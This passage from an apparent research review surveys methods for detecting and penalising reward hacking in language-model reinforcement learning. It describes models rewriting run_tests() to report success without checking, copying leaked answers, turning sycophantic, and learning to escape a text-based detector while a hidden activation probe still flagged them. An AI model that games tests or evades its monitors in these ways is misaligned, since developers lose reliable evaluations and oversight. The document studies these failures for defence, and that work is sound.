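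Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, similarly found that labelling attempted shortcuts, not just successful ones, can improve detectors. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, some with tests that the model could edit, and labelled attempted shortcuts separately from successful ones. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem, so 0.5 is chance. Where the tests were editable, several detectors trained only on successful shortcuts scored below 0.5 at recognising attempted ones, and the worst scored 0.133. Training on attempted shortcuts raised the scores to between 0.946 and 0.998.

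They also tried Qwen3-8B as a general detector, prompting it to look for cheating without any further training. It scored 0.995 on problems with read-only tests but only 0.672 on problems where the model could edit the tests. On the editable ones, their best detector that needed no extra pass through the model scored 0.996. An 8-billion-parameter judge is small, and the results with GLM 5.1 suggest that a stronger one would do better, but the gap still gives some idea of how much labelled examples help.

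Even with labels, the penalty had to be strong to reduce cheating. Jiang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests and subtracted a penalty proportional to their detector's score. In one training setup, cheating made up 81.6% of passing solutions without a penalty and 81.3% with a penalty weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 reduced it to 29.8%, and a weight of 10 to 2.7%. At a weight of 0.5, even a hack with the maximum detector score still earns 0.5, while an honest solution that fails the tests earns 0. The models had instructions to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so their starting rates are weak evidence of how often a model would cheat unprompted.

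Models can escape labelled detectors as well. Jiang and colleagues trained against a classifier that used only the words in an answer, and its score on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Cheating rose again to 46% of the passing solutions in training. The detector that reads internal activations, which they had kept out of this run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. But in Wong and colleagues' experiments, the judges kept out of training failed along with the one used in it. A detector held back as a check is probably more useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence from the detector in the gate.

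## Experiments with detectors built from synthetic examples of cheating

Wong and colleagues trained their best-performing probe on hacks that the model had already produced. A developer has no such hacks for an unlabelled exploit, but can still write pairs of short texts, one where someone games a metric and one where the same person does the job properly. These texts need not mention code, tests or any exploit that the training environment allows. They will help only if the model represents cheating on a test suite in much the same way as cheating on, say, a customer survey.

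### From paired texts to a score

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A concept direction is a list of the same length that represents the difference between two kinds of text. The simplest way to get one is to run both texts of each pair through the model and average the differences:

d = average over pairs of (activations on the gaming text − activations on the honest text)

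The two texts in a pair have nearly the same topic and length, so most of what they share cancels out. This should leave the difference between gaming and honesty, plus any accidental difference that runs through the whole set. The developer scores a new text with activations h by computing the projection s = h · d, which is higher the further h points in the gaming direction.

A method called Advantage Modification used 80 pairs of texts for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deception, and awareness of being evaluated. One shortcut pair is about a support desk that counts closed tickets. The speaker in the gaming text plans to close tickets without fixing anything and let the same problems come back as new tickets, while the speaker in the honest text fixes the underlying problem.

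They trained models in a LeetCode environment with the run_tests() loophole and compared these directions with the hacks that emerged. Scores on the shortcut direction followed the hack rate most closely. A randomly chosen hack has a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen non-hack 97% of the time (an AUC of 97.0, where 50 is chance). Directions for wordiness, formality and code style had AUCs between 51 and 57. Deception scores rose only modestly as hacking spread, and the scores of hacks and other answers overlapped a good deal. Evaluation-awareness scores rose in one model and stayed flat in the other.

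The weak result for deception may help explain why Wong and colleagues' coding probe, whose training examples included deception, did poorly. A model that overwrites its tests may represent this more as a shortcut than as a lie. But finding the best-fitting concept for Advantage Modification required a supply of known hacks. For an unlabelled exploit, one would have to guess the concept, though shortcut-taking would be a natural first guess.

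### Hacking that retreats and returns

The designers trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 200 steps with 256 answers per step. Both models date from late 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became routine in preparing models for release. Any hacking therefore probably came from the experiment itself.

In both models, hacking developed in three phases. At first, the models rewrote the tests but gained nothing, because their own programs failed the tests they had written. In one early answer, Phi-4-mini had to write a program that checks whether two strings are one edit apart. The model's replacement test treated "abc" and "abdc" as more than one edit apart, although adding one letter turns the first into the second. The program failed this test, so the answer earned only the 0.5 for compiling.

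The models then returned to solving problems honestly, but correct solutions remained scarce, and the models went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. By step 100, Phi-4-mini was writing a run_tests() that reported success without checking anything. Experiments that capped the reward for correct solutions support the designers' view that earning too little reward from honest solutions triggers the return to hacking. This is consistent with Wong and colleagues' finding that models hack less when the training problems are easier.

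The rebound makes labelled examples less useful if the developer collects them early. Early hacks contain real but mistaken checks, while later hacks contain none, so a detector built from early hacks might miss later ones. A direction built from texts about tickets and surveys does not depend on what the code looks like, as long as the model represents both kinds of hack as shortcuts. The quiet middle phase could also lead a developer to believe that the model had stopped hacking on its own.

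### How Advantage Modification penalises a high score

Advantage Modification applies a penalty that depends on how an answer's score compares with the others in its GRPO group. It first converts each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the group's average:

z = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If the standard deviation is below 0.1, the method uses 0.1 instead, so that trivial differences don't produce large z-scores. Only answers with a positive z lose reward. The designers made the penalty one-sided because a bonus for low scores could teach the model to hack in ways that keep the score down. They tried two forms:

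additive: new reward = reward − α × z

multiplicative: new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. The main experiments used α = 2. At that strength, the multiplicative form gives a negative reward to any answer with an above-average score, whether it is a hack or a correct solution, because σ(z) is above 0.5 for every positive z.

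The additive form subtracts 2 for each standard deviation that an answer's score is above the group average. A successful hack starts with 3.5, so its score must be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average before it earns less than an honest failure. That becomes impossible when many answers in the group are hacks, because they raise the average. If all hacks have one score and all honest answers a lower one, each hack is √((1 − h)/h) standard deviations above the average, where h is the share of hacks in the group. In a group of sixteen, hacks therefore earn less than honest failures only if there are at most four of them.

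The table shows the resulting advantages in groups of four, with α = 2. The first two rows use the same simplifying assumption about scores.

| Group | No gate | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hack, three honest failures | Hack +1.73, failures −0.58 | Hack −1.73, failures +0.58 | Hack −1.73, failures +0.58 |
| Three hacks, one honest failure | Hacks +0.58, failure −1.73 | Hacks +0.58, failure −1.73 | Hacks −0.58, failure +1.73 |
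| Four hacks, one scoring slightly higher | All 0 | Higher scorer −1.73, others +0.58 | Higher scorer −1.73, others +0.58 |

In the second group, the additive penalty doesn't change the advantages. It reduces the hacks' reward to about 2.3, which is still more than 0.5, and GRPO then divides by the spread, which restores the original advantages. The multiplicative penalty reverses the advantages.

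Neither form works in the third group, because the update reinforces the hacks with the lower scores, as with the graded penalties discussed earlier. A relative score can identify which answers look most like shortcuts, but it can't establish that all of them do. The one-sided design and the floor of 0.1 don't prevent this reinforcement, because GRPO turns even a tiny penalty on one answer into an advantage for the others.

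The method changes rewards before GRPO normalises them, so that the group's average and spread reflect the penalty. In the first row, this gives the honest failures a positive advantage, because the hack now earns less than they do. If the method instead changed the hack's advantage after normalisation, the failures would stay at −0.58, and the update would discourage every answer in the group. A multiplicative penalty at that stage would be even worse, because a failed attempt at hacking has a negative advantage, and a negative factor would make it positive.

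### What the penalty achieved

The designers compared both forms with two alternatives. In the first, the language model Claude 4.5 Haiku judged each answer, and answers it considered hacks lost reward. Haiku was asked only whether the answer seemed to exploit the evaluator, with no mention of rewriting tests. The second subtracted the shortcut component from the trained model's activations while that model wrote its training answers, and did not change the reward.

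The table gives hack rates after training, with solve rates on LeetCode test problems in brackets. Hacking could not inflate the solve rates because the models could not alter the tests used to measure them.

| Model | No gate | Activations edited | General judge | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% (1.2%) | 72.3% (6.1%) | 31.6% (8.1%) | 64.8% (4.2%) | 24.9% (12.0%) |
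| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% (1.9%) | 53.4% (3.0%) | 23.6% (4.3%) | 47.8% (3.0%) | 15.1% (5.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% (11.5%) | not tested | not tested | 47.9% (13.2%) | 18.1% (20.1%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% (14.0%) | not tested | not tested | 44.0% (16.2%) | 16.0% (24.5%) |

The multiplicative penalty gave the lowest hack rate and the highest solve rate in all four models. The pairs were not about overwriting tests, so this is good evidence that examples from outside programming can help suppress an exploit in code. But much hacking remained. When Phi-4-mini trained without the loophole, it later hacked in only 2.5% of answers and solved 15.2% of the problems.

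The advantage over the judge is less certain. The gaps in hack rate are about 7 points for Phi-4-mini and 8.5 for Llama, and the published rates have no error bars. The researchers suggest that editing activations and penalising with a judge are both weaker because they intervene only while the model generates answers. That may explain the result for editing, since training can still change the parameters to produce hacks in another way. But a judge's penalty changes the reward and therefore the update, as their own method does. The judge may have missed more hacks, or its penalty may have been too small.

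The designers chose α from tests on Phi-4-mini. With the multiplicative penalty, the model's hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2, and changed little at higher values. The formula explains the sudden drop. At α = 1, a hack keeps part of its reward and still earns more than an honest failure unless its z exceeds about 1.8. Under the earlier assumption about scores, hacking therefore earns more than failing honestly in any group of sixteen with four or more hacks. At α = 2, every hack with an above-average score loses its whole reward.

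Choosing the strength required labelled hacks, even though building the pairs did not. A developer who couldn't measure the hack rate might have chosen α = 1 and ended up with a model that hacked most of the time. The other three models are a fairer test in this respect, because the designers reused the strength they had chosen on Phi-4-mini.

The penalty had little effect on honest learning when models were trained in an environment without the loophole. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0% of the LeetCode problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama solved 6.8% either way. A high α could have done damage because some answers score above average even in a group with no hacks, and the multiplicative penalty removes their reward even if they are correct. In honest groups, the shortcut score presumably has little to do with whether a program is correct, so these false alarms act as noise and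 do not push the model in any consistent direction.

### Where the score comes from

The published description of Advantage Modification is puzzling because it takes the score from the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over layers between 60% and 75% of the way through the model. In models of this kind, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so all sixteen answers to a prompt would share the same score, every z would be zero, and the penalty would never apply. Rounding errors might create tiny differences, but these would affect hacks and honest answers alike.

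Since hacking fell in all four models, the training code most likely reads the answer as well, perhaps at the last token of the prompt and answer combined. Anyone reusing the method needs to know which token it uses. The choice also affects how to interpret the 97% figure, because even a score that ignored the answer could rank hacks above non-hacks if the comparison pooled answers from different stages of training. Most hacks come from late in training, when the model may represent every prompt differently.

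It is still unclear which tokens' scores a detector should use. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tracked the score for a similar direction at each token of long programming sessions by Qwen3.5-27B. The score was especially volatile shortly before the model decided to hack or carried out the hack. They consider the hypothesis that short spikes predict hacking better than a raised average does. If so, a score from a single token or an average over a long answer could miss hacks that the highest score in the answer would reveal.

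A penalty on activations also creates an incentive for the model to change them, as the experiments with probes showed. The Advantage Modification paper does not report whether the direction still detected hacks at the end of training. The remaining hacks may therefore have always had low scores, or their scores may have fallen as the model learned.

### A less successful test on Qwen3-4B

A researcher who wanted to route updates without labels tested the same idea and described the results in a forum post. The experiments used Qwen3-4B in the first version of Wong and colleagues' LeetCode environment, from their blog post *Steering RL Training*. The researcher had only one graphics card, so they reduced the batch to about 32 answers and added shortcuts to make hacking appear sooner.

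In the first experiment, each batch in the first 30 steps contained four ready-made hacks from another source. The researcher built a direction from pairs of hacked and correct solutions and used it to choose which updates to send to parameters that would later be deleted. After those parameters were deleted, the model did not hack on any of the 32 test prompts, compared with a hack rate of 32.3% without this routing.

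The researcher then repeated the experiment with a placebo, a direction built from texts about vampires and werewolves, and again the model never hacked. Even a random direction lowered the rate to 9.4%. These directions worked because the ready-made hacks were the only answers in the batch that Qwen3-4B had not written, so a direction could separate them from the rest merely by detecting text that the model would not have written. The samples were also too small to rank the three directions. With 32 prompts, 9.4% is only three hacks, and a difference between zero and three could easily be chance.

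For a harder test, the researcher trained a model without ready-made hacks and saved it once both hacks and correct solutions had appeared. The test was how well each direction could classify the model's own answers. Some pairs were written by hand, and the model generated others by writing a hacked and a clean answer to the same prompt. The researcher tried pairs about several subjects and kept those about code, which worked best.

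The measure was an F-score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged answers that really are hacks:

F = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. This version of the score gives more weight to precision because the researcher expected false alarms to do more harm than misses in routing. The researcher describes this as an inference, since earlier work on routing had varied only the share of missing labels.

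The table shows the scores at four places in the model. The adapter is a small set of extra parameters that were trained while the original ones stayed fixed.

| Where the direction was measured | Hand-written pairs | Pairs written by the model | Vampires and werewolves | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main activations | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
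| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

No direction built without labels scored above 0.5. The pairs written by the model beat the placebo everywhere, so they contained some information about hacking. The hand-written pairs, the closest equivalent to those in Advantage Modification, did worse than the placebo on gradients. The best direction built with true labels scored 0.69, so even with those labels, this type of direction made many mistakes.

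Some of these differences are probably noise. At the adapter's output, the direction fitted to true labels scored 0.30, well below the 0.45 for the direction from pairs written by the model, though true labels should not make a direction worse when there are plenty of examples. The researcher concluded that such directions were too imprecise to choose which updates to route, and instead used them to set the adapters' starting values, with partial success.

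### Why the two tests may disagree

An AUC of 97 is compatible with an F-score below 0.5 when hacks are rare. AUC measures only whether hacks tend to score higher than other answers, so it doesn't depend on how common hacks are. The F-score does, because it includes precision, which falls as honest answers make up more of what the detector flags. For example, a detector that flags 85% of hacks and 5% of other answers would have an AUC of about 97 if the scores followed bell curves of equal width. Its F-score would be 0.92 when half the answers are hacks, 0.69 when a tenth are, and 0.18 when one in a hundred is.

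*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) evaluates a reward-hack direction by AUC, by the improvement in a precision-based measure over the base rate, and by the share of hacks caught when only a fixed number of answers can be flagged. It treats results as unstable when a setting has very few hacks or very few honest answers. Reporting these measures for both experiments would show how much of their disagreement comes from the choice of metric.

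Rarity is unlikely to explain all of it. On the main activations, the direction fitted to true labels scored 0.69 on the same kind of task and by the same measure, while the directions built without labels scored at most 0.37. At least part of this gap must come from the pairs. The researcher's pairs were about code, and there were probably fewer of them, because the post describes the basic method with 20 samples, whereas Advantage Modification used 80 pairs of matched length and structure.

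The stage of training may also matter. The forum test used a model that had only just begun to hack. If its early hacks resembled those in the first phase of the rebound, which contained real but incorrect checks, they would have been hard to tell from honest work. The 97% figure comes from training in which hacking eventually took over and models wrote tests that checked nothing. A gate needs to recognise early hacks to stop a habit from forming.

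The way each method uses the score seems a better explanation than differences between models, since Advantage Modification also worked on Qwen3-4B. An F-score requires a single threshold for all prompts, so a prompt that raises the score of every answer causes false alarms. Advantage Modification compares answers to the same prompt, which removes this shared increase. Training runs without a loophole suggest that it also tolerates false alarms well. A direction could therefore be useful in a penalty even if it is too imprecise for choosing which updates to route.

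The main comparison of Advantage Modification lacks a control suggested by the vampire experiment, a training run with an unrelated direction. In tests, directions for wordiness, formality and code style rank hacks poorly, which makes a pure placebo effect less likely. But these tests do not show what happens when the penalty cancels the reward of many answers regardless of whether they are hacks. A training run with the code-style direction and the same α would separate the effect of recognising shortcuts from the effect of the penalty itself.

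### What else a direction may contain

A direction built from synthetic pairs is useful against unlabelled exploits only if it represents the same thing in the training task as in the pairs. Meek and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from code to ordinary language. They built their direction from labelled passages in which Qwen3.5-27B decided to hack or refused to, then used it to steer the finished model without further training.

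One of their methods, activation capping, changes the activations only when the score exceeds a threshold τ, subtracting just enough to bring the score back to τ. On programming tasks that could be passed only by cheating, capping reduced the model's hacking rate from 27% to 3% or lower. Directions from programming also reduced hacking on 309 natural-language tasks, but scores had a different range there, so Meek and colleagues chose new settings using 91 other examples from that domain. Advantage Modification doesn't need such a threshold because it makes comparisons within a group.

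Meek and colleagues' choice of passages also shows how easily a direction can pick up something unintended. Deciding to hack and deciding to refuse both tend to come near the end of the model's reasoning, just before it acts. Both kinds of passage differed from the rest of the reasoning in partly the same way: the cosine between their directions in the activations was 0.35, where 0 would mean no overlap. A direction that contrasted hacking only with ordinary reasoning might therefore detect that the model was about to finish. They removed this shared part by contrasting hacking with refusal, and pairs of closely matched gaming and honest texts should have a similar effect.

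Steering with even a carefully built direction can affect more than hacking. When Meek and colleagues used their direction to steer the model toward hacking while it wrote short stories, the characters lied more often under pressure. Steering away from hacking made the characters somewhat more honest. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a direction for Qwen3.6-27B based only on whether a prompt says that a machine or a person will grade the answer. Steering with that direction changed the rates of reward hacking, falsehoods and violent actions.

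Such overlap could help a gate recognise exploits that its examples never described, but it also means that a penalty may change behaviour that nobody intended to train. The overlap doesn't guarantee that every exploit will get a high score, and an exploit that the model did not represent as a shortcut could keep its full reward. Advantage Modification and the forum test each used an environment with a single loophole, so the model had no other exploit to switch to. Meek and colleagues also note that they worked with one direction at a time, and that hacking might need a richer description.

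## Experiments that search for exploits or compare with trusted training

Hand-written examples cover only the kinds of cheating that someone has thought of. A developer could instead train a second model to look for flaws in the reward and build a detector from whatever it finds. A developer could also describe honest training and distrust anything that departs from it.

### A model that searches for flaws

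Beigi and colleagues developed the searching approach, which they call Adversarial Reward Auditing, for rewards that come from a reward model. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict how much people will like a new one. It can overrate flattery, length or code written to fit the visible tests.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker is trained against the fixed reward model. A small classifier called the Auditor estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine from the reward model's internal activations. The Hacker's reward is the reward-model score plus a multiple of log A, which favors high-scoring answers that the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine. The Auditor is retrained throughout on the Hacker's recent answers and on older ones that it failed to catch.

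Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the method needs a way to choose examples of cheating without labels. It gives each answer a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C is the cosine between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, both taken in the reward model's activations. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer improves on the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred answer does, and S is 0.2. If C is 0.2, S is 1.6, and the Hacker's answer is a good candidate for an example of cheating.

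In the second stage, the developer freezes the Auditor and trains the real model on a gated reward:

gated reward = reward × A^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave an average A of 0.89 to genuine answers and 0.21 to exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula assumes positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by a small positive number would raise it.

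The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the share of cases in which the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming is the share of programs that exploit the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Length of summaries | Code gaming | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% | 31.6% |
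| No gate | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The gate did better than retraining the reward model on the same discoveries, probably because a retrained reward model is still a fixed target. With gating, helpfulness fell only from 79.2 to 78.6, and slightly more programs passed the held-out tests.

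At first, increasing γ from zero improved both honesty and usefulness. The best value was 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. Above those values, hacking kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress genuine answers. At the best values, genuine answers kept 78.8% to 81.8% of their reward, and exploits kept 5.4% to 7.3%.

These averages can hide exploits that still earn full reward. In the code setting, the Auditor misclassified 5.2% of the exploits. If those kept their full reward and the rest kept 2%, the average would be about 7%, very close to the published figure. A model in training could then learn to prefer the few exploits that the Auditor misses. This might explain why 18.4% of programs still gamed the tests, nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning.

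The test set behind the retention figures also seems to have been easy. A detector that misses 5.2% of exploits and wrongly flags 5.6% of genuine answers must have an AUC of at least 0.89 on that test set. Beigi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.84 for the code Auditor elsewhere, so the 0.84 must come from harder examples.

### Exploits that the search doesn't find

The quality of the search matters. With the standard Hacker, 71% of the suspected exploits were real, and sycophancy after gated training was 36.4%. When the Hacker trained directly on the gated reward, only 44% were real and sycophancy rose to 39.8%, because ordinary good answers also earn that reward. Reducing the Hacker's incentive to escape the Auditor to a fifth of its usual strength left code gaming at 29.6% instead of 18.4%.

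A Hacker that starts from the same model as the real training run and trains against the same reward model will probably find many of the same exploits. It is less likely to find exploits that become common only after long training, since the Auditor stops learning before the real run begins.

The suspicion score S also misses any exploit that earns no more than the preferred answer. G is then zero, so S is zero and the exploit never becomes a training example. This would apply to every hack in the LeetCode environment, where overwriting the tests earns as much as solving the problem. The Auditor also needs to read a reward model's activations, and a test suite has none. Beigi and colleagues name flawed preference data as a limitation. If people preferred flattering answers, the Auditor learns to treat flattery as genuine.

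The cross-domain tests come closest to showing what happens with an exploit that the search never found. An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit gated training in an environment that rewarded another:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Length of summaries | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
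| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Every Auditor reduced every exploit, but this may not reflect broad transfer. The Auditors trained on sycophancy and length detected code gaming only slightly better than chance, with AUCs of 0.58 and 0.55, and detectors that weak should not prevent much cheating.

Another of their experiments, which suggests an explanation, trained an Auditor on randomly chosen negative examples, and its average AUC was only 0.58. As a gate on Llama-3.1-8B, it still lowered sycophancy by 18 points and code gaming by 17 points, and shortened summaries by 103 tokens. The transfers to and from code gaming in the table are no larger than these reductions. A gate that reduces all rewards more or less at random may weaken the reward relative to the term that keeps the model near its starting point, and so slow all learning.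 The transfers between sycophancy and length are much larger, at 30 points and 169 tokens, so in those cases the Auditor probably recognised something the two exploits share.

The comparison is rough because the cross-domain figures appear to come from a different model, Llama-2-7B. Still, there is good evidence for transfer only between two exploits that both make an answer more pleasing to a reader. For code gaming, the Auditor had to be trained on code gaming.

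### Grouping answers by their gradients

A detector can also look for two kinds of behaviour in the model's answers without knowing what they are in advance. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called GRIFT. (This is a different group from the one that wrote the survey of reward hacking.) In their main environment, BigMath, each prompt includes the correct answer to the mathematics problem, disguised as a problem number. The model can copy the answer and write plausible reasoning around it, which a judge reading the text may not notice.

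GRIFT summarises each answer by its gradient, meaning the change in the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. It selects the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, adds small adapters to them and computes the gradient for the adapters only. A fixed random projection compresses the result to 1,024 numbers, which GRIFT scales to a standard length to form the answer's fingerprint.

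A standard clustering method, K-means, then divides the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and labels them as hacks or honest work, without being told what the loophole is. The group with more honest answers becomes the honest group, and GRIFT scores every other answer by its distance from the two centres:

hack score = exp(−d_hack) / (exp(−d_hack) + exp(−d_honest))

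Here d_hack and d_honest are the squared distances to the centres of the two groups. The method needs judgements on 32 answers, and these only have to identify which group is more honest. This tolerance is useful because the judge overestimated how many answers were honest. In the coding version of the task, it labelled between 94% and 100% of the answers it assessed from the honest group as honest. Replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one, to see whether the model still solved the problem, showed that only 55% to 59% of that group was honest. The figure for the other group was below 10%, so the judge still correctly identified the more honest group.

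Wang and colleagues use GRIFT to filter data for fine-tuning, rather than at every step of reinforcement learning. They stop training before hacking takes over, sample answers to all the training problems and keep those with correct final answers. They then discard the answers that GRIFT flags and fine-tune the model on the rest. They compare this with keeping a random selection and with filtering with TRACE, a detector that cuts the model's reasoning short to see how early it can give the answer. The table shows how many test problems Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved without relying on the leak.

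| Training | BigMath | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the leak | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with the leak | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Stopped early, then random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then filtered by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Stopped early, then filtered by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% |

On BigMath, most of the improvement over uninterrupted training comes from stopping early. The filter adds about 5 points over random selection there, and about 7 points on code. The test sets are small, with 440 mathematics problems and 271 coding problems, so GRIFT's lead over TRACE on BigMath is about nine problems. A developer may also lack the knowledge needed to choose when to stop. The experimenters stopped at step 10 on BigMath, and by step 20, hacks made up 92% of the rewarded answers they checked.

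The filter would have failed if it had started late. GRIFT's F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall, was 0.77 at step 5 and 0.67 at step 15, then dropped to 0.16 at step 20. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so when nearly all the answers are hacks, it splits the hacks between both groups. The filter probably does even worse on an unlabelled exploit that is rare. If 600 of 1,000 answers are honest, 390 use exploit A and 10 use exploit B, the two groups will largely separate A from honest work. The B answers will join whichever group their gradients fit best, and the 32 answers that the judge reads will probably include none of them.

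Using more groups could help, but the developer would have to know how many to look for. On a set of multiple-choice logic problems, where the exploit was guessing, a third group had emerged by step 25 and made detection worse. Runtime is another obstacle to using GRIFT at every step. Wang and colleagues report about 2.8 minutes per sample, so a batch of 256 answers would take about 12 hours on the same hardware.

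### Allowing only the directions of clean training

A developer can restrict how the model's parameters may change instead of judging individual answers. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, using the same BigMath leak and 3-billion-parameter model. They are a different group from the one that built the SimHack simulator, and they present the work as a preliminary study.

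They began by comparing a run that hacked with one that didn't. For each weight matrix, they took the total change since the start of training and found the output direction that accounted for most of it. In the clean run, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so training kept changing the weights in roughly the same direction. In the hacking run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower on average, and below 0.1 in some layers.

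Their method, trusted-direction projection, first trains the model briefly on clean worked solutions. It then breaks the resulting change in each weight matrix into directions, ranked by size, and keeps the top K. During reinforcement learning, it replaces each gradient G with

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, where K is called the rank, and Λ weights each direction by its share of the clean change. Any part of the gradient outside the span of these directions is removed.

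Ordinary training reached a reward of about 0.9 within about 50 steps, nearly all of it from copying leaked answers. With a rank of 5 or 10, the model reached this stage at about step 200. With a rank of 1, it had not reached it by step 400, where the published curves end. The next table gives the true reward, measured on problems without the leak.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
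|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients so that training converges where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. Training may still converge on an exploit that reliably earns reward.

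The true rewards after two passes look better than the delays would suggest, probably because of when they were measured. If Deng and colleagues' batch size counts answers, as is usual, two passes take about 190 steps, and the last column would show the runs at ranks 5 and 10 just before they began to hack.

A low rank makes the model less flexible, because it can learn only what a few directions allow. Rank 1 delayed hacking longest and had the lowest peak of the three, though the gap was only 0.02 and the table has no error bars. The restriction could limit learning much more on a task that requires new skills. The comparison also lacks a reinforcement-learning run without the leak, which would show how much honest learning the restriction prevented.

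Discarding most of the gradient may also delay hacking by slowing all learning. Projecting the gradient onto the same number of random directions would test this, much as the vampire texts tested concept directions. The comparison includes other ways of smoothing training but no random projection.

The method does not depend on recognising exploits, so in principle it could work against exploits that nobody has labelled. But it would fail against an exploit that the model can learn through the trusted directions. The projection restricts only the output side of each weight matrix, so the model can still learn which inputs trigger a given output. Copying a leaked number and reporting a calculated one may need quite similar outputs, which could be why ranks 5 and 10 only delayed the hacking.

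### Forecasting the effect of an update

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, test whether learning from each new piece of experience would make the agent worse by its current standards, whereas a restriction on directions treats all experience alike. They use small agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. These agents learn from stored transitions, each of which records a situation, an action, the reward and the situation that followed.

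The agent first learns from experience that contains no hacking, which gives it a model of the reward and an estimate of future rewards. When a later transition brings an unexpected reward, the method trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. It then tests both copies and scores them with the current reward model and estimates. The agent keeps the transition only if

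score of the copy trained with it ≥ score of the copy trained without it

In one grid world, for example, the agent earns reward by moving a box upwards. The full version adds a cell that gives a false bonus of 5, which the agent can collect repeatedly by continuing to move the box down. A copy trained on the bonus does this, and the reward model gives it a low score because that model was trained on a version without the bonus.

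The method has a guarantee that depends on how accurate the scores are. If each score is within ε of the copy's true performance, accepting a transition can lower the forecast performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, and the method never rejects a transition that would raise performance by more than 2ε. But the developer doesn't know ε for an exploit that nobody has labelled.

In all seven environments, the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Much of this was due to the clean experience. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the gate and trained on the frozen reward model's predictions, the agents did equally well in five of the seven. Without the gate, performance collapsed in one of the other two, where crossing a punishment cell carries no penalty if a supervisor is absent.

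They also compared rejecting suspicious transitions with giving them a large negative reward, and rejection worked better. In this system, at least, penalised transitions stay in the agent's memory and teach both copies to avoid the exploit. The copy trained on a new instance of the exploit then no longer adopts it, so its score doesn't fall. The detector relies on that fall, so the method lets the transition through.

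The gate fails if the agent's standards already favour the exploit. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the course. If the clean experience includes those bonuses, the reward model learns to value them. Unfamiliar situations also cause errors. For example, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten made detection less consistent, although the change was purely visual.

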